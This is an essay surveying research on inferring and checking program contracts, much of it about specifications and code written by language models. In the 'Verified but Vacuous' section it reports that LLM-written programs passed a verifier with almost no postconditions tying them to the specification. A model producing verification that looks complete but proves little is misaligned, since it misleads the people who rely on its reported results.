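A language model can help decide which assumptions are reasonable. *Memory-Safety Verification of Open Programs With Angelic Assumptions* (Takhar, Bijlani and colleagues, 2025) presents Seeker, which uses a model to collect common patterns in code that handles blocks of memory. A formal procedure then adapts these patterns to the program. On their benchmarks, Seeker recognised 79% of the false alarms and didn't dismiss any real bugs.

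### The client still needs an assertion

The driver checks came with ready-made rules, such as a ban on using null pointers, so driver developers didn't have to write assertions. Dualis, however, needs the programmer to write one, because contracts derived from a caller are only as strong as what the caller must achieve.

Writing one assertion is still far less work than writing a contract for every function, and it was all the programmer had to supply in the set example. A stronger assertion, that the sum equals the total of the distinct numbers the client had inserted, would also have ruled out the library that stores only zeros, because no true contracts for that library could prove that assertion.

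## The case for requirements stated or confirmed by people

The programmer in the set example had to write only one assertion, but no tool could have been sure of writing the right one. Code, including the callers' code, shows what its author decided to build. If a coding agent misunderstood a request, it may well have written both a function and its callers from the same misunderstanding, so they will agree with each other. On this view, what the program should do has to come from a person, and a tool then has to put it into a form a machine can check.

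Lahiri calls this second step intent formalization. It is meant to close what he calls the "intent gap", the difference between what a user wants and what the program does. His example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the user might want [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], with only the numbers that appear once. Language models typically write code that does the first. If the user meant the second, the code is wrong, and a caller written by the same agent would probably expect the wrong answer too.

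Lahiri writes the second meaning as a two-part postcondition: every number in the result must appear exactly once in the input, and every number that appears exactly once in the input must be in the result. This rules out [1, 2, 3, 4] but still allows [1, 1, 3, 4], so even a careful two-line specification can be incomplete.

He describes a range of specifications, from partial to complete:

| Kind | For this request | How a tool uses it |
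|---|---|---|
| Test | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] must give [1, 3, 4] | Runs the program on that input |
| Code contract | The postcondition, written as assertions | Checks every run that occurs |
| Logical contract | The postcondition, in a language made for verification | Tries to prove it for every input |
| Domain-specific language | A complete description in a specialised notation | Generates correct code from it |

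The last kind suits narrow fields. One system has turned the written standards for 20 network formats into verified parsers. In other fields, Lahiri would start with a few tests for the most ambiguous parts of the request, and go further only if the program needs to be more reliable. *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling* (2026) likewise recommends using examples when a full logical specification would be hard to write or understand.

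### Confirming a claim instead of writing it

TiCoder, which Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) present in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, finds these ambiguous places automatically. For example, a user who asks for a function that recognises lowercase sequences joined with an underscore may or may not want it to accept "aa_bb_cc", which has two underscores. TiCoder has a model write several candidate programs and several tests, runs every test on every candidate, and asks the user about the test that splits the candidates most evenly. If ten candidates split five to five, either answer eliminates five of them, whereas a nine-to-one split may eliminate only one.

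The user can say that the test is right, that it is wrong, or that the function should never receive this input. The first two answers help determine the postcondition and the third helps determine the precondition, so the user supplies parts of a contract without having to write one.

In a study, 15 programmers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it, and reported less mental effort. In a larger test, a reference solution answered TiCoder's questions in place of the user, and the models' success rate rose by about 46 percentage points on average within five questions. These results are good evidence that confirming small claims helps, but they don't show that the programmers couldn't have written the tests themselves. Fakhoury and colleagues do cite earlier research in which users had difficulty supplying enough tests in advance.

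*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on that point. Its tool translates Python code into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, so that the description stays faithful to what the code does. A model then compares the description with the user's request and generates questions for the user about possible mismatches. Four of the eight people in the main user study had little programming experience and probably couldn't have written a formal postcondition. The success rate for all eight still fell between the rates that a simulated user had reached with two different models. The study included only eight people and eight tasks, so this evidence is preliminary.

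Yuan and colleagues also examined 394 bugs in code from two models. More than 80% were visible in the English description, and underspecified requests caused 44% to 47% of those. In these cases the model made a plausible guess about something the user hadn't specified, which is the problem Lahiri describes.

People are less reliable when they have to judge a formula. *SpecSyn* (2026) reports that 17 graduate students, all trained in the specification language, rated model-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones. But a highly rated specification can still be wrong. Lahiri gives the example of a specification for finding the common elements of two lists, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required only that every element of the result be in both lists and that no element appear twice, so an empty result always satisfied it. An automated check found the gap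 by testing whether the specification would reject wrong outputs. Asking a reviewer whether an empty list is an acceptable answer for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] would probably be safer than showing them the formula.

### How well models formalise a requirement

Even when a person has stated a requirement clearly, a model usually has to translate it. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. For each problem, an agent had to write a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The researchers then ran the specifications on hidden tests, many of which came from "hacks", inputs contestants devised to break one another's programs.

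They illustrate the possible mistakes with the simpler task of finding the first position of a number k in a sorted list, or returning −1 if k isn't there. In the list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], the first 20 is at position 1, counting from 0.

| Mistake in the specification | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The precondition requires each number to be larger than the last | It rejects this valid list |
| The precondition doesn't require a sorted list | It accepts [3, 2, 3] |
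| The postcondition doesn't allow −1 | It rejects the correct answer for k = 24 |
| The postcondition allows any position that holds k | It accepts position 3 for k = 20 |

A specification had to pass every test, and problems had more than 200 tests on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. GPT-5.3-Codex would have reached 76.6% if the tests had checked only that its specifications accept what they should, which means that many of its specifications were too permissive.

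Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of the 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification, so the difficulty of the problems doesn't fully explain its errors. It was also a poor judge of its own specifications, approving 49 of 191 wrong ones.

These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) tested later models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on a different set of 189 tasks. In a single attempt, the models wrote correct specifications for 59% to 64% of the tasks. The researchers then let an agent ask up to three or up to ten clarifying questions before the model wrote the specification. Another model answered as the developer. It had seen the reference solution, so its answers were better informed than a human developer's would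 usually be. The best combination of models gained 6.3 percentage points and the worst lost 4.2, but none of the changes was statistically clear. Most of the losses were in postconditions, which suggests that the models obtained useful answers but failed to express them formally.

Expecto (Lee and Heo, 2026) makes the translation easier by splitting it into steps. Like FM-Agent, it works from the top down, but it divides the requirement instead of the program. In one contest problem, a bomb clears all walls in its row and column of a grid, and the program must determine whether one bomb can clear every wall and, if so, where to put it. Expecto's model first writes an outline in which a "yes" answer requires a valid position where a bomb clears every wall, and a "no" answer requires that no such position exists. The model leaves "valid" and "clears every wall" as English descriptions at first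 and formalises them in later steps.

After each step, a solver checks the unfinished specification against examples from the user. Suppose the model defines a valid row number x in a grid with n rows by 0 ≤ x < n. In one example, the grid has a single cell and the correct answer is row 1, column 1. The definition would require 1 < 1, which is false however the unfinished parts are filled in, so Expecto rejects the definition immediately.

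Lee and Heo compared Expecto with two versions of an earlier tool that writes the whole postcondition at once. The table gives the number of specifications that accepted all the correct behaviour in the tests and rejected enough of the incorrect behaviour, which for the real Java bugs meant detecting the bug.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Expecto | Better version of the earlier tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, basic programming problems | 164 | 103 | 86 |
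| APPS, contest problems | 127 | 59 | 24 |
| Defects4J, methods with real Java bugs | 501 | 42 | 14 |

Expecto solved 59 of the APPS problems when given three of the user's examples per problem, and 40 without any. On Defects4J it did much better than the earlier tool, but still succeeded on only 8% of the methods. Another 401 specifications accepted all the correct behaviour but missed the bug. The model also saw the buggy source code along with the developers' comments, so this wasn't a pure test of formalising requirements. Expecto used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and a current one could well do better.

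Showing a model the code can lead it to copy the code's mistakes into the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a written requirement and a C program, without saying whether the program was correct. For 903 faulty programs, each model wrote a faithful specification only about a quarter of the time. In 185 attempts, the faulty program passed verification, because the specification followed the program's mistake (111 attempts) or was too weak (74). The same thing happened with the body-derived contract for from_keyword, except that here the models also had the requirement. Having the models work out the contract from the requirement before looking at the code raised the number of faithful specifications only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709 attempts.

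### Programs that pass with little to prove

A model that writes both the program and its specification can also leave the verifier with very little to check. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and a tool translates it into Python. The verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems.

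The researchers then checked whether each accepted program had a postcondition that mentioned at least one predicate or function from the separate specification file. Only 1.9% did. Another 3.4% had a postcondition that mentioned none of these, and 94.7% had no postcondition. Dafny had still proved some things about the programs without postconditions, such as that they finish, but not that their answers were right. Results were similar on two other benchmarks, where 2.7% and 2.3% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that mentioned a predicate or function from the specification file.

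Vempaty and colleagues point out that a missing tie doesn't prove that a specification is empty, because a programmer can write a good postcondition directly in the function without referring to the separate file. They object to reporting 99.1% as if it measured correctness, but they don't blame the method, whose example prompt contains no postcondition and relies on test expectations that Dafny assumes during the proof.

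A tie doesn't guarantee a good specification either. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and its postcondition refers to a predicate called MaxCorrect. If MaxCorrect requires only that the result be at least 0, a function that always returns 0 will pass, even for [5, 3, 7].

The researchers' pipeline rejects any component without the tie. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed on another. Possible causes include weak specifications like MaxCorrect, mistakes in the translation from Dafny to Rust, and mistakes in the tests themselves. The totals don't show how common each cause was.

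### Who would review thousands of contracts?

If models can't be trusted to write specifications, people have to check them, and the obvious objection is the work of reviewing thousands of internal contracts. A rough estimate of that work comes from Yuan and colleagues, whose tool generated between 0.05 and 0.26 questions per line of code, depending on the model and the benchmark. At those rates, the 143,000 lines of Claude's C Compiler would produce between 7,600 and 38,000 questions. At a minute each, one person would need between three and sixteen working weeks to answer them. The rates come from much smaller Python programs, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The tool's questions were often useful, since more than half of them led to a change in the code.

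People have intentions about what a compiler should do, but usually not about a helper function that an agent invented while writing the compiler. Someone asked to approve that function's contract might have nothing to compare it with, even if they had more time.

Confirming only the top-level requirements would avoid both problems. In the earlier example, caller needs y > 10 at the end, which gives f the contract r > 5. If a person confirms y > 10, nobody has to review r > 5, because a solver checks that the contract is strong enough for caller and that f satisfies it. A badly chosen contract can make the proof fail, but it can't make the solver accept a program that violates y > 10. This argument doesn't apply to tools like FM-Agent, where a language model does those checks and may get them wrong.

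It also depends on the person confirming the right thing. In the earlier example, an f that always returns 6 satisfies y > 10, even if the person wanted something more specific. The experts who approved the specification for common elements made this kind of mistake. A tool could reduce the risk by showing the person that this f makes y equal 11 for every n and letting them say whether that is acceptable.

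Larger programs need more than one top-level requirement, but the number may still be manageable. Lahiri suggests asking people to review class invariants, which are conditions that a whole module must preserve. He says that a single well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of contracts for individual functions. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes a system that also saves people effort, by running each new test case on the current program before asking a person to approve it. If the program already passes, the system doesn't propose the case as a counterexample.

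The second option is to ask the user about the contracts on which callers disagree. Suppose one caller of the function that removes duplicates needs four numbers back from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], and another needs three. A tool can detect this conflict but can't tell which caller is right. The user can settle it by answering one question about that list. TiCoder uses the same method, but with candidate programs instead of callers.

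But no one is asked if the callers agree or there is only one. TiCoder also misses the error when all its candidates misread the request in the same way, and callers written by a single agent seem especially likely to share a misreading. A top-level example could expose some of these shared mistakes, so the two options work better together than either does alone. They would still miss a mistake that all the callers share and no confirmed requirement covers. None of these studies measured how often that happens or how often callers disagree.

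## Do callers reveal errors that the function's own code hides?

Most tools that infer contracts start from the function's own body, which is the right choice for several jobs. Every function has a body, even one with no callers, and the body determines what the code does. A tool can also start with the functions that call nothing and work upwards, so it always has a callee's contract before it needs one. But Ding and colleagues read the callers because they expect a contract inferred from a faulty body to repeat the fault. It is harder than it looks to establish whether contracts inferred from callers are any better at exposing such faults.

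### What the body alone can give

*Integrating Symbolic Execution with LLMs for Automated Generation of Program Specifications* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents SESpec, a tool that calculates much of a contract instead of guessing it. It uses symbolic execution, which runs code on symbols instead of particular numbers. For a function that returns −x if x < 0 and x otherwise, symbolic execution follows both paths and records the result on each. Together these facts make up the strongest postcondition, the most informative statement that is true of every result.

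Symbolic execution doesn't supply the invariants that loops need, so SESpec gives a language model a template with gaps to fill, then checks the result with a conventional verifier. In an example from aerospace software, a function adds up the first len numbers in an array and stores the total as a checksum. Without the template, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each proposed an invariant that fails if len is negative, in which case the loop never runs. SESpec's template covers that case separately. The tool found the same postcondition when the researchers hid the property that the program was meant to satisfy, and hiding such properties made its results only slightly worse on two sets of benchmarks.

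Spec-Agent, presented in *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis* (Suresh, Korczynski and Vanegue, 2026), works on much larger programs. It has a model write a contract from a function's code and any documentation comments. It then turns the contract into an assertion and runs the function under a fuzzer, a program that generates huge numbers of varied inputs. If an input violates the contract, the model gets that input and tries again.

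The evaluation of Spec-Agent covered 1,159 functions from two C++ codebases, BDE and BlazingMQ. Using a small open-weight model, Spec-Agent produced contracts that survived the fuzzer for 85.87% of the functions in BDE and 77.73% in BlazingMQ. Claude Opus 4.6, working as a general coding agent, did so for 81.48% and 66.69%. Excluding contracts that were just "true", which any function satisfies, lowers Spec-Agent's figures to about 81% and 65%. Two experts read 100 contracts from each codebase and found no false ones.

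Like NLForge's summaries, contracts of this kind are well suited to finding crashes. SESpec's default precondition is the least demanding one that keeps memory accesses safe, and a checker can then test whether every caller meets it. The contracts also suit regression checks, since a detailed enough contract inferred from last month's version will expose a change in behaviour this month. Suresh and colleagues suggest using such contracts to translate old C++ code into Rust, where a team may want to keep even the quirks of the original.

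### How an accurate description hides a mistake

None of these uses requires anyone to know whether the original behaviour was right. Spec-Agent treats an input that violates a contract as evidence against the contract, never against the code. If the code is wrong, the refinement loop brings the contract closer to the faulty behaviour.

The earlier caller passes x = n − 1 to f and must finish with y = r + 5 above 10. The developer wanted f to return x² + 6, but suppose the body returns x² − 6. The strongest postcondition is then r = x² − 6, which the body satisfies despite the error. Whether the caller reveals the error depends on where the caller's own contract came from.

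| Contract for f | Contract for the caller | Where the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| r = x² − 6, from f's body | y = (n − 1)² − 1, from the caller's body | Nowhere |
| r = x² − 6, from f's body | y > 10, from a person | In the caller, where y = −1 for n = 1 |
| r > 5, from the caller | y > 10, from a person | In f, which returns −6 for x = 0 |

A body-derived contract can therefore preserve the error up to the first function with an independent requirement, where the check fails. In this example, the caller-derived contract catches no additional errors, but it makes the check fail in the function that needs fixing. This is an advantage in a compiler, where a faulty function may be seven calls below the entry point and every contract on the way up would have to preserve the relevant detail.

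Both methods would miss a body that returned x + 6, for the same reason that "always return 6" passed earlier.

A contract can also be true but so loose that a broken function would satisfy it. Suresh and colleagues list a contract for a function that writes a formatted message into a block of memory. The contract allows the function to return either −1 or a number of bytes that it can access in that block. A version that always returned −1 and wrote nothing would pass.

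### One comparison on the C compiler

The most direct evidence that callers help comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see how much they contribute. Ding and colleagues ran a reduced version of FM-Agent on Claude's C Compiler, and it found 57 bugs, while the full tool found 339. The reduced version worked from the function bodies alone and asked the model directly whether each body met its contract, but it tried to trigger suspected bugs in the same way as the full tool.

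The gap is large, but the researchers changed the source of the contracts and the method of checking at the same time. Two of the four possible combinations are missing:

| | Contracts from bodies alone | Contracts from callers, the C standard and bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers outright | 57 | Not reported |
| Hoare-style reasoning | Not reported | 339 |

If Hoare-style reasoning with body-derived contracts would have found 300 bugs, the reasoning would explain most of the gap, and the richer contracts would add only 39. If it would have found 80, the contracts would matter far more. The two changes may also depend on each other, because careful reasoning would not reveal a bug that the contract repeats.

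Even the contracts differ in more than one way. If the reduced version used "only" the function bodies, as Ding and colleagues write, it lost the C standard along with the callers. It is also unclear whether callers were needed in their from_keyword example, because the C standard or the model's own training probably supplied the fact that "nullptr" is a keyword. Giving the model the body and the standard but no callers would test this. If its contract still left out the faulty filter on first letters, the callers weren't needed to reveal this bug.

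A contract that described each function body exactly would have exposed none of the 57 bugs, so the model probably drew on function names, comments and its general knowledge of compilers. "Body-derived" contracts written by a language model therefore contain some evidence of intent, which leaves less for callers to supply.

BMC-Agent doesn't settle the question either, because Sun and colleagues have the model draft each contract from the function's body and its callers together. So far, the evidence supports FM-Agent's full method over its reduced version, but it doesn't show how much the callers contribute.

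### Rules mined from many callers

The better evidence that calls contain usable rules mostly predates language models. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) looked for errors in Linux and OpenBSD without knowing the systems' rules in advance. It inferred programmers' beliefs from their code. For example, using a pointer implies that the programmer believed it wasn't null, while comparing it with null implies that the programmer believed it might be.

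One of their checkers found functions that can fail by returning a null pointer. It initially treated every function as able to fail, then counted how many callers checked the result before using it. If nearly all of them did, the few that didn't were probably wrong. The checker used these counts to rank its warnings from most to least credible. It found 195 errors and raised 37 false alarms. Of the errors, 116 involved functions that the researchers hadn't previously known could return null.

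That is an impressive result for a method that needs no specification, but the errors were in the callers. The majority of callers established a rule and a minority broke it. FM-Agent has to use the callers as evidence of errors in the function they call instead. The rule "this function may return null" can't provide that evidence because it constrains only the callers.

The work by Engler and colleagues does include one check that caught faulty callees. Linux lets each device driver supply its own "write" routine, which receives an address from a user's program. The operating system must not use such an address directly, because a malicious program could then take control of the machine. Fifty-five of the routines handled the address safely and two did not, and both failures were real security holes. The evidence against the two faulty functions came from other functions with the same job,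 not from their callers.

Later researchers mined preconditions in a similar way. In *Static Specification Inference Using Predicate Mining* (2007), Ramanathan, Grama and Jagannathan inferred from source code what must hold whenever a program calls a given procedure. In *Path-Sensitive Inference of Function Precedence Protocols*, they inferred rules about the order of calls, such as that a program must set up a lock before acquiring it.

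The largest of these studies, *Mining Preconditions of APIs in Large-scale Code Corpus* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2014), analysed almost 120 million lines of open-source code to find preconditions for Java's standard library. Programmers often put a call inside an "if" that tests the arguments. Such a test may be a precondition, or it may be specific to one program. *Consensus-based Mining of API Preconditions in Big Code* (Nguyen and Dyer, 2015) explains that the method keeps the conditions that appear in the majority of a large number of uses.

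It recovered 75% to 80% of the known preconditions, and 82% to 84% of those it proposed were right. It also found five preconditions missing from human-written specifications, and an expert confirmed all five. Turning such rules into reliable bug reports is harder. Amann, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) observe in *Investigating Next Steps in Static API-Misuse Detection* that tools for finding misused library functions typically miss many errors and raise many false alarms.

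These results support using callers to infer a function's preconditions, but not its postconditions. *Inferring Concise Specifications of APIs* (2019) reviews earlier methods and notes that those based on call sites infer preconditions or the order of calls, but no postconditions. A function that returns the wrong value usually breaks a postcondition. For example, callers' checks on arguments can show that divide should never receive y = 0, but not that its remainder is wrong.

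The other difficulty is that new code may lack the callers this kind of mining needs. Rajan and colleagues list its assumptions: widely used code has many clients, most of the clients work, and people tend to fix the broken ones eventually. Java's standard library meets all of these conditions, but a helper function in a program that an agent finished last week may have only two callers, neither in use for long.

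The callers also need to be reasonably independent. Engler and colleagues compare them to witnesses, whose agreement is convincing because there are many of them. Even in Linux, programmers had pasted one faulty piece of driver code, which used a pointer before testing it for null, into twenty places. A method that counted callers would count these as twenty independent pieces of evidence. When the same model has written every caller, the whole codebase may have this problem to some degree.

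### When one model wrote both sides

Programmers can make the same mistake without copying from each other. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities write an anti-missile program from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss it. They then ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced about 126 such inputs.

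About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This is valid in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision, so it gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' mathematics, not the specification. One of their hypotheses is that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. If so, a high proportion of the mistakes left in code that an agent has tested thoroughly may be ones the agent tends to repeat.

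Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They obtained 48 working programs from five agent systems and found 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (4, 1) and (8, 0), that circle has a radius of 8.5, but a circle of radius 4 can contain them all.

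Using a different agent system helped only a little. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same system, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different systems.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, most of them small or old by current standards, on 224 contest problems. In 65.9% of pairs, the two programs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, this rose to 71.8%.

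They also measured how much reliability improves when several programs vote on each answer. Five programs from the same model achieved 24% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and five from a mix of models achieved 44%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. This suggests that adding a program from a different model helps more than adding another from the same model, though programs from different models still don't fail independently of each other.

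All three studies, however, compared programs that do the same task, whereas a caller does a different task from the function it calls. A caller that needs to know whether three points fit in a circle would normally act on the function's "yes" or "no" without working out the circle itself. It doesn't share the geometrical mistake, but nothing in its code contradicts the mistake either. The correlations therefore can't show how often callers share an error with the functions they call.

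When a caller and a callee share an error, it is more likely to concern what the callee is for, as with the request to remove duplicates. An agent may also copy an error from the callee if it reads the callee's code before writing the call. For example, a function that reads a settings file might return an empty list when the file is damaged, instead of reporting an error. An agent that has read this code may write a caller that treats an empty list as normal. A contract derived from that caller would repeat what the function's body does, so it would not reveal the fault.

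Suppose 100 functions are faulty, and the callers of 30 share the mistake. Callers alone can then expose at most 70 of the faulty functions. If the callers of another 40 accept the wrong result because they don't depend on the part that is wrong, the limit drops to 30, even if the checker misses nothing. These numbers are invented, and no study has measured the real ones.

### An experiment that would decide it

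The cheapest useful step would be to test the two missing combinations for Claude's C Compiler. Both checkers should receive identical contracts, so that any difference in their results comes from the checking. Researchers would also need to test the callers and the C standard separately to distinguish their effects. At FM-Agent's average of about 400,000 tokens per function, a full run on the compiler would use roughly two billion tokens. This is expensive but feasible, and testing a sample of functions would cost much less.

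That would show how much the callers add in one program, but not how much they would add if a different model had written them. To find that out, researchers would have to generate new programs and vary three things.

| What varies | Settings to compare |
|---|---|
| Source of the contract | Body, callers, or both, each with and without written standards |
| Checker | A direct answer from a model, or Hoare-style reasoning |
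| Authors of caller and callee | One model in one session, one model in separate sessions, or two models |

Suppose contracts from callers expose 60 of 100 faulty functions when two models wrote the code, but only 40 when one model wrote all of it in one session. Shared mistakes would then hide about 20 faulty functions. If the contracts exposed 55 when one model worked in separate sessions, most of those misses would come from the agent having seen the callee, and developers could avoid them without paying for a second model.

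The experiment should count how many correct functions each method flags, since a method that flags everything would expose all 100. It should also include a condition with meaningless function names, because a model can infer a lot about what a function should do from a name like from_keyword, which appears in the body and in every call.

The most important choice is the source of the faults, which should be mistakes the agents made themselves. Planting bugs in working programs is easier, but the callers in those programs were written for a correct function, so they can't contain the same mistake. Planted bugs would therefore overstate how well callers reveal errors. Something independent of both the function and its caller, such as a set of hidden tests written by people, should determine what counts as a fault.

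## What the callers in a codebase cannot supply

Even if that experiment went well and contracts derived from callers exposed most of the faulty functions, the contracts would still miss requirements that don't appear in any caller. An entry function has no callers to read. Other functions have callers outside the codebase, some of which may be hostile. The callers that a tool can read rarely show whether a function should keep data secret or finish quickly.

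### Where the chain can start

For an entry function, FM-Agent has only the function's body and domain knowledge, so it depends heavily on the domain knowledge.

| Starting point | What it can settle | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard or documentation | Which results are right | It omits some cases, or the program departs from it on purpose |
| Prompt or commit message | What someone wanted from this program | It is short and ambiguous, or an agent wrote it |
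| Reference implementation | The expected output for any input | Its bugs and arbitrary choices become requirements |
| General property, such as "never crashes" | That certain failures don't happen | It says nothing about the right answer |

A good standard is probably the best of these, because people wrote it without looking at the program. RFC 1950, a short standard that defines the zlib format for compressed data, requires the first two bytes, read as one number, to be a multiple of 31. A common opening is 120 and 156, which gives 120 × 256 + 156 = 30,876, or 31 × 996. Rules like this are easy to turn into formulas. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude has proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950.

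Most programs have only their own documentation. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that reads a Python module's code and documentation and infers properties that should always hold, such as that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once. The agent then searches for inputs that break these properties and reports the failures it considers genuine. Because it infers the properties partly from the code, they can repeat the code's mistakes.

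A document may also describe a different program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, cite a test in which Claude had to write a formal description of how the database Etcd implements Raft, a published method for keeping copies of data consistent. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original Raft paper, which had little to do with Etcd. That description is at least independent of Etcd's code, but using it as a contract could cause false alarms wherever Etcd's developers deliberately departed from the paper.

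Prompts are the closest record of what the user wanted, but a short prompt can leave a lot unspecified, as the request to remove duplicates did. Commit messages are weaker evidence if an agent wrote them, because an agent that misread the request will describe its misreading as the goal.

A reference implementation can supply the expected output for any input, without anyone writing a formula. FM-Agent uses GCC and DuckDB this way. But some of a reference's behaviour is arbitrary. SQL doesn't fix the order of rows unless the query specifies one, so another engine may return the same rows as DuckDB in a different order and still be right. Someone has to tell the tool which differences to ignore.

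A reference implementation can have bugs too. Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython* that Python has no precise written definition, so in practice the language is defined by the behavior of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. They had Claude translate CPython's functions into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and prove properties of the translations. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash CPython or corrupt its memory. A new interpreter that had to match CPython in every case would need to reproduce these faults.

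### Proving that test programs never crash

A general property needs no document or reference. The largest example of this approach is a project by Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 22, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, all of them in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software.

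The project began with the libraries' existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that receives a block of bytes and passes it to the library. For a library that reads XML documents, it might look like this:

```
fuzz_test(data, size):
    parser := new_parser()
    parse(parser, data, size)
    free(parser)
```

A fuzzer runs this test repeatedly and checks for crashes, but it can't try every input. There are 2⁶⁴ possible eight-byte inputs, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than half a million years.

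Anthropic and Theorem turned the tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. They proved this for 239 test entry points in a few weeks.

A fuzz test is a helpful caller of the library. It has to call the library's functions in a permitted order and pass the true size of the data, but the data itself is arbitrary. The test shows how outsiders may use the library, and the theorem adds the requirement that nothing crashes when they do.

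Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant with a small core program that checks every step and rejects invalid proofs. People therefore don't have to trust Claude's reasoning, but they do have to trust the statement of each theorem and the mathematical model of the processor and operating system. OpenNET reports about 180 million lines of proof in total, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 per instruction.

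The proofs are about compiled programs, so they would catch a crash that the compiler introduced. They also cover the supporting code that the compiler builds into the program, which proofs about source code can miss. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes an account of fuzzing a program verified in Lean. The fuzzing found no memory errors in the application code in 105 million runs, but it exposed two bugs outside the part the proofs covered. According to the original post on kirancodes.me, the program implemented zlib, and one bug was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

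Claude also found bugs in the libraries, and Anthropic says some had escaped detection for years. OpenNET puts the number of bugs in the hundreds. They included logic errors and buffer overflows, such as one in the XML library libexpat. Claude patched bugs as it worked, so some proofs apply to corrected versions and not to the code people were using. It could not prove some targets. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is publishing the specifications for these targets, along with the proofs for targets that needed no changes.

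The guarantees have several limits:

- They cover only the library code that the fuzz tests reach.
- They assume a program with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory.
- They don't cover dynamic linking, where a program loads some of its code when it starts, or faulty hardware.
- They apply to programs compiled for RISC-V processors, while most computers and phones use x86 or Arm chips.

The restriction to RISC-V may not last. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux. Leip notes that x86 instructions are harder to model than RISC-V instructions but much more widely used.

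Even without all these limits, the theorem would not show that the libraries produce correct results. An XML parser that ignored its input and returned immediately would satisfy it, as would one that dropped the last letter of every name. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) makes the same point about logic bugs, which break the implicit rules for how software should work but rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect.

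A fuzz test can include assertions about results. For example, it might compress a block of data, decompress it and assert that the original comes back. The theorem rules out failed assertions, so it would then cover that requirement too. But someone has to write the assertion, and without it every contract derived from the test will be about avoiding crashes, like the one for divide that required only a remainder below the number of slots.

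### Callers outside the codebase

Many functions also have callers that a tool can't read. A function is exported if code outside its own file or library can call it. In the packet parser discussed earlier, both read_u32 and parse_packet are exported. Internal callers always give read_u32 four readable bytes, but Sun and colleagues point out that an outside caller might pass fewer. It might also pass parse_packet a length greater than the real one. Either mistake can cause an out-of-bounds read.

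A precondition derived from a function's callers hides any bugs triggered only by inputs those callers never pass. If every internal caller passes f a number x ≥ 0, the checker never examines f(−1), although an outside program may make that call. Contextual contracts, which need to hold in only one program, have the same limitation.

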